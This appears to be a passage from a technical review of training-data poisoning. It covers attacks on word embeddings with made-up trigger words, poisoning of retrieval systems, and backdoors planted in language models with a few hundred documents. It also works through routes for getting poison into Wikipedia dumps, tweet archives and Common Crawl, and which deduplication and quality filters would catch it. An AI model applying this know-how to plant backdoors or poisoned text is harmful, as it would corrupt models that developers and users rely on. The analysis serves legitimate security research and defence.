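Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, assume that the attacker has the model's weights. They argue that this is realistic because many search applications use open models, and one of the models they attacked had been downloaded more than 300 million times. Their attacker doesn't need to read the text collection. In one test, they used queries from a public dataset to make ten passages and inserted them into the Harry Potter books, which a chat program searched for answers. For 65 per cent of 20 new questions, at least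 one of the passages was among the three results the program used. Without the optimised text, the same message was among the three results for 5 per cent of the questions.

An attacker needs the model but not the corpus to attack dense retrieval. When poisoning word embeddings, the attacker benefits from rough knowledge of the corpus and can't know the exact model, because it hasn't been trained yet. HotFlip exploits the weights of one trained network, which other networks don't share. Added word sequences change cooccurrence counts, and any embedding algorithm that trains on the text will learn from those counts. The success rates aren't comparable, because the retrieval attack has to get a passage into search results, while the poisoning attack has to move a word's embedding during training.

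### What victims publish

Schuster and colleagues state that the algorithm and its hyperparameters are "typically public". They also think that GloVe users are unlikely to choose very different settings, since these might produce worse embeddings. They don't support either claim with a survey of published embeddings.

Some victims publish their algorithm and describe their training data. The 2024 Stanford vectors are named after their algorithm, GloVe, and Carlson and colleagues describe the corpora in detail, including the date of the Wikipedia dump. Any published file of word vectors also shows the dimension and the vocabulary, because it lists every word with its vector. The window size, the count cutoff and the number of epochs don't appear in the file, but according to the GloVe tests, an attacker can succeed without knowing them.

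An attacker can also guess hyperparameters from software defaults. Schuster and colleagues trained SGNS and CBHS with the default settings of Gensim, a widely used library, and changed only the number of epochs and the vocabulary limit. Many other users probably keep the defaults too.

An attacker has to predict how the next embeddings will be trained, but documentation describes only past training. A project that has published GloVe vectors before will probably use GloVe again. A company that trains vectors for its own search engine may never publish anything about them, so an outsider would have to guess the algorithm, which is the most important detail to get right.

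## How many sequences are needed as the corpus grows

A larger corpus should protect existing words, because the attacker's text then makes up less of what the algorithm learns about them. It should protect much less against an attack that uses a made-up word, which occurs only in the attacker's text. Both conclusions rest mostly on formulas, since Schuster and colleagues did not test the same number of added sequences in corpora of different sizes.

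### The share of Wikipedia

The benchmark attack added at most 1,250 sequences per word pair, or 13,750 words. *Four billion words and a few numbers* (AmericanLemming, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, gives the size of the English Wikipedia as 3,077,580,920 words on 3 January 2018, 17 days before the date of the dump used in the experiments. The additions for one pair therefore made up at most about 4.5 words per million. Over the following year Wikipedia grew by about 617,000 words a day, or 13,750 words about every half hour.

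The same additions would be a smaller share of the English Wikipedia today, below 0.00028 per cent, because it had over 5 billion words in December 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the larger of the two Stanford corpora, which has 220 billion tokens, they would be about one word in 16 million.

A word's vector depends mainly on its own row of counts, so these percentages of the whole corpus are a poor guide to whether an attack will work. The attacker's share of the word's row matters more. For a made-up word, that share is 100 per cent in a corpus of any size.

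### A made-up word

Suppose the clean text grows to g times its size with the same mix of subjects, while the attacker's text stays the same. The made-up word s keeps its count with each context word v and its row total C(s). The row total of v and the grand total Z both grow by a factor of about g, so the ratio inside the PMI becomes

C(s,v) × [g × Z] / (C(s) × [g × C(v)]) = C(s,v) × Z / [C(s) × C(v)]

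The factor g cancels, and the SPPMI cell stays the same. The target word's row also keeps its values, because all its counts grow together. The table below applies this to "zorvex" from the earlier example, assuming that all its cooccurrences come from the attacker:

| | Original corpus | 16 times as much clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Count of "warm" with "zorvex" | 8 | 8 |
| Total for "zorvex" | 16 | 16 |
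| Total for "warm" | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Grand total Z | 1,048,576 | 16,777,216 |
| SPPMI of "warm" and "zorvex" | 6 | 6 |
| Second-order prediction, "zorvex" and "bread" | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| First-order prediction, "zorvex" and "bread" | 0.50 | 0.45 |

As the corpus grows, only the first-order prediction falls, because its divisor N(u,v) contains the ratio Z/C(s), which rises as "zorvex" becomes rarer. Having 16 times as much clean text lowers the combined prediction only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33.

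GloVe's BIAS table behaves the same way if the bias terms follow log C(u) − ½ log Z, as they approximately should. Each context word's bias term then rises by ½ log g and the made-up word's falls by the same amount, so their sum doesn't change.

The calculation leaves out the attacker's own effect on the totals of other words, which is also small. In the résumé attacks, Schuster and colleagues increased the target word's occurrences by at most 13 per cent, which would shift a cell by less than 0.2 when using base-2 logarithms.

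This analysis is based on the formulas, not on experiments, and it implies too much if taken literally. The successful résumé attacks used hundreds of sequences per word, but by this logic a handful might be enough, because the SPPMI cells would also stay the same if the attacker added a tenth as many sequences in the same proportions.

### Why a made-up word still needs many sequences

The attacker may need somewhat more sequences for a larger corpus, partly because each sequence holds only ten context words. At that length, 1,250 sequences hold at most 12,500 context words, including repeats. A frequent target word may have thousands of neighbours with positive cells in its row, and the attacker has to imitate a good part of that row. The number of such neighbours also grows with the corpus, because pairs of words too rare to appear together in a small corpus do appear together in a large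 one. The formula alone doesn't show how many more sequences the attacker needs.

The victim's cut-offs also set a minimum for the number of sequences needed. Carlson and colleagues gave a vector only to words that occurred at least 20 times in their corpus of Wikipedia and newswire, which had 11.9 billion tokens. This left 1,291,146 words. They compared several thresholds, aiming to filter out very rare, noisy words without losing uncommon but important ones. With a minimum of 20, the trained vectors agreed best on average with vectors calculated directly from the cooccurrence table by weighted least squares.

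Twenty sequences are enough for a new word to meet a fixed minimum of 20 occurrences, however much text the victim adds. But if the victim keeps only the most common words, a new word needs more occurrences as the corpus grows, because existing words occur more often. Carlson and colleagues kept at most 1.2 million words for the corpus of 220 billion tokens.

Carlson and colleagues don't give the number of occurrences a word needed to make this list, but their other corpus allows a rough estimate. There, the 1.29 millionth most common word occurred about 20 times. The larger corpus has 18.5 times as many tokens, so if rare words make up the same share of both, the cut-off would be around 370 occurrences. In the résumé experiment, successful change sets against GloVe averaged 211 sequences with the smaller safety margin, which would fall short of that cut-off, and 661 with the larger margin,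 which would pass it. The real cut-off could be quite different, since Reddit posts and web pages contain different rare words from newswire. Carlson and colleagues also built a separate vocabulary for each part of the corpus before merging the vocabularies, so text planted in only one part may have faced a different cut-off.

GloVe's weighting function reduces the influence of small counts. The new Stanford vectors use the standard cutoff of 100, which gives a count of 20 a weight of 0.30 and a count of 5 a weight of 0.11. Almost all the counts an attacker adds are this small. In one benchmark attack that Schuster and colleagues checked, only about 0.3 per cent of the planned increases for context words were larger than 20.

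If every weight in a word's row shrinks by the same factor, the best-fitting vector for that row doesn't change, provided the other words' vectors stay fixed. But each training step corrects the vector less, so the vector may still be partly random when training ends. GloVe's optimiser, AdaGrad, may partly compensate because it adapts the size of its steps to past corrections. More sequences raise the weights and should help. The clean corpus hardly matters here, because the weights in the made-up word's row depend on the attacker's counts, and GloVe visits each nonzero cell once per epoch whatever the corpus size.

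A larger vocabulary can also make a rank goal harder to reach. The first Stanford vocabulary is about three times as large as the 400,000 words in most of the 2020 experiments. If the extra words were distributed like the others, about three times as many would lie closer to the target than the source word does, so a source word that ranked fourth in the smaller vocabulary would rank about eleventh in the larger one at the same cosine. But many of the extra words are rare names and misspellings, which may not be distributed this way.

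### An existing word

An existing source word has a row of counts from the clean text, and the attacker can only add to it. If the word occurs 5,000 times in the clean text, 1,250 added occurrences make up 20 per cent of the new total. If it occurs 50,000 times, they make up 2.4 per cent.

The logarithm reduces the effect of this dilution. Suppose "warm" occurs near the source word 64 times as often as chance predicts in the attacker's text, and exactly as often as chance predicts in the clean text. For the word with 5,000 clean occurrences, the attacker supplied only a fifth of the total, so the overall ratio is 0.2 × 64 + 0.8 × 1 = 13.6. The cell still reaches log₂ 13.6 = 3.77, well over half of the 6 it would have for a made-up word.

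The old associations hardly weaken. For example, if a clean neighbour has a cell of 6 and never appears in the attacker's text, its cell falls only to 6 + log₂ 0.8 = 5.68. The source word keeps its old neighbours as it gains new ones, which limits how close it moves to the target. The next table estimates the result for a target whose row consists only of the attacker's context words, when the source word has an equal number of old neighbours and shares none of them with the target. The estimate assumes that each occurrence adds the same total to the row.

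| Clean occurrences | Attacker's share after 1,250 additions | New cell, k = 1 | New cell, k = 5 | Second-order prediction, k = 1 | Cosine if the vector is a weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (made-up word) | 100% | 6 | 3.68 | 1 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 3.77 | 1.44 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 2.4% | 1.34 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

With k = 5, the setting in the 2020 experiments, the new association disappears from the table at 50,000 clean occurrences. The logarithm reduces the effect of moderate dilution, but the cutoff at 0 can erase what remains of a weak association.

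The last column comes from a theory less favourable to the attacker. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proved a result about words with several meanings, such as "tie" (a piece of clothing or a drawn match). Under a particular model of how text arises, the word's vector is close to an average of the vectors its separate meanings would have, weighted by each meaning's share of the occurrences. An attacker who adds 20 per cent of the occurrences in effect gives the word a second meaning with a weight of 0.2. If the two meanings' vectors are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between the word's vector and the new meaning's vector is 0.2/√(0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.24.

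To test the theorem, Arora and colleagues merged random pairs of words in Wikipedia into single artificial words and retrained the embeddings. With GloVe, the artificial words' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted vectors for both 10 and 1,000 pairs, and 0.77 for 30,000. This supports the averaging rule, but an average over random pairs doesn't show how well the rule holds when one use is 40 times as common as the other, which is the case that matters here. The theorem also depends on a random-walk model that real text may not follow. The effect of dilution could lie between the two columns.

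The best evidence comes from the attack on company names in tweets. Its weakest, middle and strongest versions limited the added sequences to 2.4, 20 and 33 per cent of a name's total occurrences after the attack, unless a cap applied. At the 2.4 per cent limit the full solver's counts didn't change, but at the 20 per cent limit the number of names it labelled as places more than doubled. The experiment can't show which of the two theories is more accurate, because it measured the solvers' labels and not the cosines.

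Schuster and colleagues say they linked the number of additions to a word's frequency to avoid detection. The frequencies of common words are fairly stable, so a defender could watch for sudden jumps, whereas new words often appear and spread quickly on Twitter (their example is "covfefe"). The link also keeps the attacker's share of the row constant until the additions reach a cap, which was 2,500 for the weakest and middle limits and 5,000 for the strongest. For a name with 100,000 occurrences, the middle attack could therefore supply only 2.4 per cent of the total, the same as the weakest.

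The attacker must add text in proportion to the corpus to keep the same share of an existing word's row. Stanford's larger corpus is roughly 70 times the size of Wikipedia in early 2018. A word with 5,000 occurrences in that Wikipedia might have about 350,000 in Stanford's corpus, and supplying 20 per cent of the total would take nearly 90,000 sequences instead of 1,250. A victim can also dilute an attack by repeating text that outsiders can't change. Carlson and colleagues put two copies of the newswire archive into their smaller corpus to balance the growth of Wikipedia, which raised the clean counts of existing words but didn't change the count of any made-up word in Wikipedia.

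The benchmark on 100 word pairs somewhat overstates how well attacks on existing words work. The source words came from the 100,000 most common, so about half ranked below 50,000th. In the corpus of tweets, a word of that rank occurred about 250 times. Counts in Wikipedia were presumably higher, but for many source words, 1,250 additions were probably a large share of the word's total occurrences. The median rank of 2 therefore doesn't show that 1,250 additions would move a very common word.

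The largest corpus in the 2020 experiments was the full Wikipedia, which is smaller than a web crawl. One experiment used a smaller corpus that included Common Crawl text, but the limit on the attacker's additions shrank in proportion to the corpus, so that test doesn't show what happens when the attacker's share falls.

### Poisoned documents in language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of test on language models, which learn to predict the next token of a text. The models they trained had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They planted a backdoor, a fault that appears only after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

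The researchers trained each model size on about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so larger models got more text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Using 100 documents didn't produce the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which at 20 tokens per parameter was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, somewhat more than Stanford's larger corpus.

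In further tests, Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In one test, a trigger made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In others, they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset, with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

Later work has qualified the finding. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports experiments in fine-tuning models to answer a user called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment. With 500 poisoned examples and a batch size of 128, more clean data weakened the effect once the total exceeded 64,000 examples, the point at which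 batches contain less than one poisoned example on average. But some clean data helped. For a fixed dataset size, the rate of German answers rose and then fell as the poisoned share grew. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which measures poison as a share of tokens, found that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and on how far training has progressed.

The result for language models resembles the analysis of made-up words. In both cases the attacker trains the system on something that rarely appears in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't counteract the poisoning. This doesn't apply to existing words, because clean text keeps reinforcing their old associations. Souly and colleagues describe their backdoors as a narrow subset and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

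Even for made-up words, the figure of 250 poisoned documents can't be applied directly to word embeddings. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while a sequence has at most 11 words. The language model attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after a trigger, whereas the embedding attack tries to rank a word high among another word's neighbours. The language models trained on more data were also larger, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Word vectors usually have 100 to 300 dimensions, regardless of the size of the corpus.

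The systems also learn differently. Souly and colleagues found that packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each example less effective, and they suspect that poisoning a language model takes a certain number of successive training steps on such examples. GloVe trains on a finished table of counts, so the grouping of the sequences doesn't affect it. Word2vec is closer to a language model because it also learns through successive updates.

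Both kinds of estimate count only text that reaches the training corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a planted web comment has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up there. It divides the 250 documents by that chance, which gives about 190,000 pages that an attacker would have to plant text on.

A researcher could test this directly on word embeddings by adding the same 1,250 sequences to 1 per cent, 10 per cent and all of Wikipedia, once with a made-up source word and once with an existing one, and training GloVe on each resulting corpus. The largest of these runs would take about four hours on the hardware that Schuster and colleagues used.

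## Getting sequences into Wikipedia, social media and web crawls

Papers on these attacks report the number of attack sequences in the victim's training file. Schuster and colleagues wrote their sequences into a local text file and did not edit any public source. An attacker who has to post in public may need to write far more, because editors will remove some of the text and the victim may never collect the rest.

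Schuster and colleagues justify the shortcut by describing large public corpora as open to outsiders and "weakly monitored", so additions can survive until training. An addition reaches training only if the site lets the attacker post it, it stays up until someone collects it, and the victim's copy includes it.

The shortcut also affects how the algorithm counts the text. Each sequence had its own line in the file, and GloVe doesn't count across lines. In the middle of a Wikipedia article, a window of 10 would reach five words past each end of an 11-word sequence. These would add 1.29 to the source word's row, compared with 4.57 from the planned words, so about a fifth of the row would come from the surrounding text. For a sequence of only the source and target words, the target's share of the source word's row would fall from 100 per cent to 17 per cent. Schuster and colleagues did not test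 sequences inside articles. Tweets avoid the problem because each one gets its own line.

### Edits and reversions on Wikipedia

People can edit most Wikipedia pages without an account, and their changes appear at once, according to *HelloFresh* (2024), a paper that tests language models on human editing decisions. Some pages are protected against vandalism. Other editors watch recent changes and can undo any they object to. In January 2024 they undid about 300,000 of some 7 million edits, or 4 per cent.

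Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how long such edits stay up. They took all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by the phrases editors commonly use to describe them. For each reversion, they measured the time since the previous edit.

| Time since the edit | Reversions that took longer |
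|---|---|
| 5 minutes | about 50% |
| 30 minutes | about 35% |
| 1 hour | about 32% |
| 1 day | about 10% |

Half of all reversions came within five minutes, but some took much longer. The method probably underestimates how long bad text survives. The measured time is too short if the vandalism happened several edits before the reversion, and the figures omit text that nobody noticed. On the other hand, the figures also include reversions of clumsy or disputed changes, which may take longer to spot than vandalism.

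These times matter because people who train on Wikipedia normally use a dump, an official snapshot of the encyclopedia. A dump keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if an editor reverts the text a minute later. Carlini and colleagues found that outsiders could roughly predict when each article would be copied. They estimated that if someone had made one well-timed malicious edit to every English article, 6.5 per cent of those edits would have ended up in the dump. At that rate, getting 250 edits into a dump would take attempts on about 3,800 articles.

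The estimate is cautious in that it allows only one attempt per article and, where the copying time is uncertain, assumes the case least favourable to the attacker. However, it leaves out Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on IP addresses, which Carlini and colleagues expect to keep a real attacker below 6.5 per cent. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. They made no edits because vandalising Wikipedia would have been unethical, so the study doesn't show how editors would respond to a real campaign.

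### Many edits with the same odd word

Reversion times for ordinary vandalism may be a poor guide to how long a poisoning attack would last. Much vandalism consists of single, unrelated edits, whereas the successful résumé attacks on GloVe used an average of 211 to 661 sequences that all contained the same made-up word.

If an attacker spreads these sequences over many articles and editors revert each edit as quickly as ordinary vandalism, the chance that ten edits all survive the first hour is 0.32¹⁰, or about 1 in 90,000. So an editor will almost certainly find at least one within an hour, and could then search Wikipedia for the made-up word and remove the other copies. Because a made-up word is easy to match, administrators could also set up an edit filter, which flags or blocks matching edits when people try to save them.

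The edits would then tend to survive or disappear together, so an average survival rate doesn't describe this risk well. If nobody searches for the word, many copies might reach the dump, but if someone does, the dump might contain none.

If the source word already exists, such as a company name, searching for it would also turn up thousands of legitimate uses. But a human reader would still easily see that a line such as "warm fresh zorvex rolls warm" is nonsense, even with a real word in place of "zorvex". Schuster and colleagues also made more natural-looking sequences to get past automatic filters, but they did not test whether Wikipedia's editors would remove them.

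Accurate, readable text has a much better chance of staying. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits that a group called Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 articles. The group adds sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains. The paper describes the edits as factual and in line with Wikipedia's policies, though one of its authors belongs to the group.

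The study examined how these edits influence language models and did not test word vectors, but it shows that a few volunteers can place over a hundred passages favouring one topic without breaking the rules. A passage about a restaurant chain's caged hens puts the chain's name near words such as "cage" and "eggs", which is the kind of change an attacker would want for an existing word. But someone who writes real sentences has less control over which words appear and how often. It would also be hard to give a believable reason for using a made-up word in hundreds of them.

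### Changes to Wikipedia's snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can predict when a particular article will be copied. They calculated that copying in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5 per cent of articles if editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism. The true figure is probably lower, because about a tenth of reversions take more than a day, and those edits would survive the whole copying period.

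The second defence is to hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that is reverted from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither defence would stop an attacker who picks articles that get little attention, or who makes small changes that look valid to reviewers but affect a trained model. An attacker with many accounts could also put the text back after each reversion.

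Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since changed its dumps, apparently for other reasons. On 12 January 2026 it decided to publish a new kind of export alongside the old dumps and to produce both only once a month, according to an entry in its public task tracker, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Until then, it had copied the English Wikipedia twice a month.

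The new exports come from a central table of page revisions. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) says this change should make it possible to guarantee a level of service. The plan the Foundation described in 2024 also includes a regular job that looks for revisions that are missing from the table or don't match. This keeps the table faithful to Wikipedia, including any vandalism not yet reverted. None of these task descriptions mentions poisoning, a random copying order or a waiting period for corrections.

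The old system also remains in use. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the old text dumps as deprecated and directs people to the new exports. But in the tracker discussion, one user listed several tools that depend on the old system's file of current articles, and the Foundation replied that it has no plan to drop that file. The weakness that Carlini and colleagues found may therefore still exist in that file. Their 6.5 per cent figure doesn't apply to the new exports, which are made differently and would need a new measurement.

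Monthly dumps make poisoning harder for an attacker who ignores their timing, because an edit on a random day is now made about 15 days before the next dump on average, and most reversions come within one day. An attacker who times edits to the dump still has one chance a month.

The attacker also can't be sure which copy the victim will use. Stanford trained the word vectors it published in 2025 on a dump from 20 July 2024, part of a mid-month series that the Wikimedia Foundation has since ended. Some copies are faulty, and in September 2025 users told the Foundation that the checksum files for the latest English dump, used to verify downloads, were far too small. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, offers another version of the English and French text, prepared for machine learning and updated in May 2026. Text that stays on Wikipedia for months will probably be in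 all the later copies, while an edit that lasts an hour might get into one.

### Smaller language editions

Carlini and colleagues repeated their estimate for 35 other languages. The share of articles in which a malicious edit could have reached a snapshot ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2 per cent. The share was higher than in English for 22 of the languages.

Carlini and colleagues attribute the higher of these figures mainly to the copying process, which takes less time for a small edition and is therefore easier to predict. The figures don't show that smaller editions have weaker moderation. Low values don't show that an edition is safe, either. In editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the researchers could estimate the copying time only roughly, so their cautious method gave a very low estimate. They also recognised only some of the reversions in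 each language, and none of the researchers actively contributed to any edition of Wikipedia.

Failures in small Wikipedia editions are more direct evidence about moderation. In 2020, a reader pointed out that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written thousands of articles in the Scots Wikipedia over several years. Many were essentially English with altered spelling. Any fluent speaker could see that the text was wrong, but too few of them were checking it.

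Brazilek and colleagues cite research by Kharazian and others on how a small group captured the governance of the Serbo-Croatian editions of Wikipedia. Reversion times mean little in such an edition, because the people who decide what to revert may approve of the misleading text. Holding back the snapshot wouldn't help either, since that defence relies on trustworthy moderators.

Neither case was an attempt to poison a model, but the Scots articles would have affected any word vectors trained on that edition, because one person's errors made up a large share of the text. A deliberate attacker would benefit from the same lack of readers. The attacker would also need to add fewer sequences to a small corpus to change an existing word's vector.

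### Tweets and other social media posts

For the experiment with company names, Schuster and colleagues downloaded an archive of the Spritzer stream for October 2018 and randomly selected about 45 million English tweets from it. Spritzer was a free live feed of roughly 1 per cent of all public tweets. Many other researchers used it because it was the simplest way to get a large sample.

Because of the sampling, an attacker would have had to post many more tweets than the number of sequences needed. If each tweet had a 1 per cent chance of entering the feed, getting 250 sequences into the archive would have taken about 25,000 tweets in a single month. The stronger attack with "evilcorporation", which allowed up to 2,500 sequences, would have taken up to 250,000. Selecting only some of the archived tweets for training would have raised both numbers.

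Such a campaign would not make the word unusually common. Sampling affects all words alike, so a word ranked around 50,000th in the sample would have about the same rank on Twitter as a whole. The accounts would be easier to notice, because thousands of nonsensical tweets containing the same unknown word look like spam. However, deleting the tweets might not help, because a live feed records tweets as they appear, and the archive may contain one that Twitter removed an hour later.

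Twitter, now called X, ended free access to feeds of this kind in 2023, and Reddit began charging for large-scale access the same year. Existing archives are still useful for training, but attackers can't add text to them. An attacker's posts can reach a new embedding only if the platform itself, someone who pays for access, or someone who gathers posts in another way collects them. Fewer outsiders can now train on fresh posts, so there are fewer potential victims.

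Some word vectors are still trained on social media text. Reddit supplied nearly a third of the larger Stanford corpus. To poison such a corpus, an attacker would have to post the sequences before the text was collected, possibly years before anyone trained on it.

### Web pages in Common Crawl

Common Crawl regularly collects billions of web pages, but each crawl covers only part of the web. It takes more pages from domains that many other sites link to, so a new website without incoming links may never be included. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* also lists three ways sites can keep crawlers out: a robots.txt file, which contains rules for automated visitors; limits on how many pages one address can request; and legal agreements.

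An attacker can try to avoid this problem by commenting on pages that Common Crawl already visits. The same study estimated how often this would work. The researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for comment sections. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the software that prepares training text for language models.

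| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages so far |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment remains after the software extracts the text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes the cleaning filters | 5.5% | 0.13% |

The final figure is a share of all pages, most of which have no comment section. The study estimates that 250 poisoned documents would require about 190,000 pages, but only about 6,300 of those would accept comments, so an attacker would have to write far fewer than 190,000 comments. The strict filters at the last step are designed for language models, and someone who trains word vectors may clean the text less thoroughly. With no filters, about 72 per cent of the planted comments would reach the training text.

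In other respects, the estimate is optimistic about the attack. It counts every comment section as open, even if the site requires an account. It assumes that moderators approve the comment and leave it up until the crawler arrives. It also uses pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and the next crawl may not return to all of them. Moderators would probably reject comments made up of ten disconnected words around an unknown one more often than questions and answers like those in the test.

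The study also examined automated advertising, which places outsiders' text on a very large number of pages. It found that this would not work because the crawler's plain-text output doesn't include the text of the ads, so even widely seen ads would add no training text.

Carlini and colleagues consider Common Crawl harder to protect than Wikipedia because it has no community of editors who could correct a snapshot, and because a web page can change completely between two visits for innocent reasons. They suggest that users could trust content only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who controls a few sites, but might not stop one who posts comments on thousands of them.

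## What data cleaning removes before training

Victims usually clean the text they collect before training on it, which may remove some of the attacker's sequences. Schuster and colleagues skipped this step in most of their experiments by writing the sequences straight into the training file. They tested one kind of filter separately, on tweets.

The attacker's sequences are either repeated pairs such as "zorvex bread" or 11-word lines with varied context words. Nobody seems to have tested ordinary rules for removing duplicates or filtering by length on either form, so the effects described below are inferred from the rules' published descriptions.

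### Cleaning rules for word vectors

Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*, trained vectors on Wikipedia and Common Crawl with fastText, an extension of word2vec that also uses parts of words. They used a program to identify the language of each line of web text, and kept only lines that had more than 100 characters and a confidence score of at least 0.8. They then removed repeated lines from both sources, which cut the web text by 37 per cent and the Wikipedia text by 21 per cent. Schuster and colleagues did not attack fastText, but these cleaning rules would work just as well for other algorithms.

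Removing duplicates can improve word vectors, so victims have reason to do it even if they aren't concerned about security. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, report that removing repeated sentences significantly improved their word vectors, especially with Common Crawl. They don't give scores for vectors trained without this step, so the size of the gain is unclear.

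Wikipedia text often gets lighter treatment. For the smaller of the two recent Stanford corpora, Carlson and colleagues extracted the text from the dump, removed leftover markup and lowercased it. They don't mention filtering by length or removing duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that Wiki-40B, a cleaned set of Wikipedia text, excludes redirect pages, but that its creators don't mention removing any other duplicates.

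The larger Stanford corpus is a sample of Dolma, a public dataset of 3 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI built for training language models. Its documentation, *Dolma* (2024), lists the rules for each source. These are the ones that matter most for added sequences:

| Source | What a text needs to stay in |
|---|---|
| Web pages | An English score of at least 0.5 |
| | Between 50 and 100,000 words |
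| | At least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" |
| | End punctuation on at least half of its lines |
| | Repeats in no more than 30 per cent of its lines |
| | No earlier copy of the same page or paragraph |
| Reddit | An English score of at least 0.5 |
| | At least 500 characters for a comment, or 400 for a post that opens a thread |
| | At least three more votes for than against, if it is a comment |
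| | No earlier copy of the same text |
| Wikipedia | More than 25 words on the page |

For Reddit, the main text of the documentation gives the figures in the table, but an appendix gives a minimum of 500 characters for both types of post. Stanford didn't use Dolma's version of Wikipedia.

### Newer rules for near-duplicates

Developers of recent language-model datasets also remove nearly identical texts. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a web corpus that began with 252.6 billion documents. After filtering these with simple rules, the developers removed exact copies, then near-identical documents, then passages that recur in different documents, keeping at least one copy of each passage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with a final check that compares suspected duplicates word by word. It describes losing some texts that aren't duplicates as acceptable.

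*FineWeb2* (2025), which covers a multilingual dataset, gives enough detail to calculate what such a method would catch. The method, called MinHash, splits each document into overlapping runs of five words and estimates the share s of runs that two documents have in common. It does this with 14 groups of eight sampled values, and it treats two documents as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group. The chance of that is

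1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance is over 99.9 per cent for documents that share 90 per cent of their runs, 77 per cent for those that share 75 per cent, and 5 per cent for those that share 50 per cent.

An 11-word line contains seven runs of five words. If two such lines differ only in the last word, they share six of the eight distinct runs between them, and the method has a 77 per cent chance of treating them as duplicates. If they share the source word and the five words before it but differ in the five words after it, they share only two of 12 distinct runs, and the chance falls to about 1 in 120,000. The method would therefore miss nearly all of the attacker's 11-word lines, even if each were a separate document.

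Most of these datasets were cleaned by comparing whole documents, but some were also cleaned by checking the text within them. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of small language models, removed 205,560 duplicate sentences or paragraphs and 3,951 segments that were too short. It also rejected texts with many repeated phrases or few different words. A line such as "zorvex bread" would probably break several of these rules.

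### Applying the rules to the added sequences

The next table assumes that each sequence stands on its own line, as it did in the 2020 experiments.

| Rule | Repeated two-word lines | Varied 11-word lines |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of each line (Grave and colleagues, web and Wikipedia) | One copy stays | All stay |
| More than 100 characters (Grave and colleagues, web only) | None stay | Very few stay |
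| Rules for web pages (*Dolma*) | A page of such lines fails | A page of such lines probably fails |
| Minimum length on Reddit (*Dolma*) | None stay as separate comments | None stay as separate comments |
| Wikipedia preparation (Carlson and colleagues) | All stay | All stay |

The 100-character rule is strict for 11-word lines. Ten of the characters are spaces, so the words would need to average more than eight letters. Language detection would probably remove few of these lines. The detector that Grave and colleagues used relies on runs of two to four letters, so it should classify a list of ten English words as English even if the list makes no sense.

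A web page consisting only of 11-word lines would escape Dolma's duplicate rules but probably fail its quality rules, because the lines have no end punctuation and would seldom include very common words such as "the" and "of". The Dolma paper reports that random strings similarly got past the removal of duplicates but failed the quality rules.

All of these rules apply to whole lines, paragraphs or documents. A sequence inside a longer paragraph is kept or removed with the rest of it, and a search for duplicate lines won't match it to other copies. But the surrounding words would make the attack less precise.

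Removing duplicate lines most weakens the attack that requires the least knowledge, in which the attacker only repeats the source and target words together. If the victim keeps one copy of each line, 1,250 repetitions become one. The attacker then has to use 11-word lines and find suitable context words for them from the victim's corpus or a surrogate.

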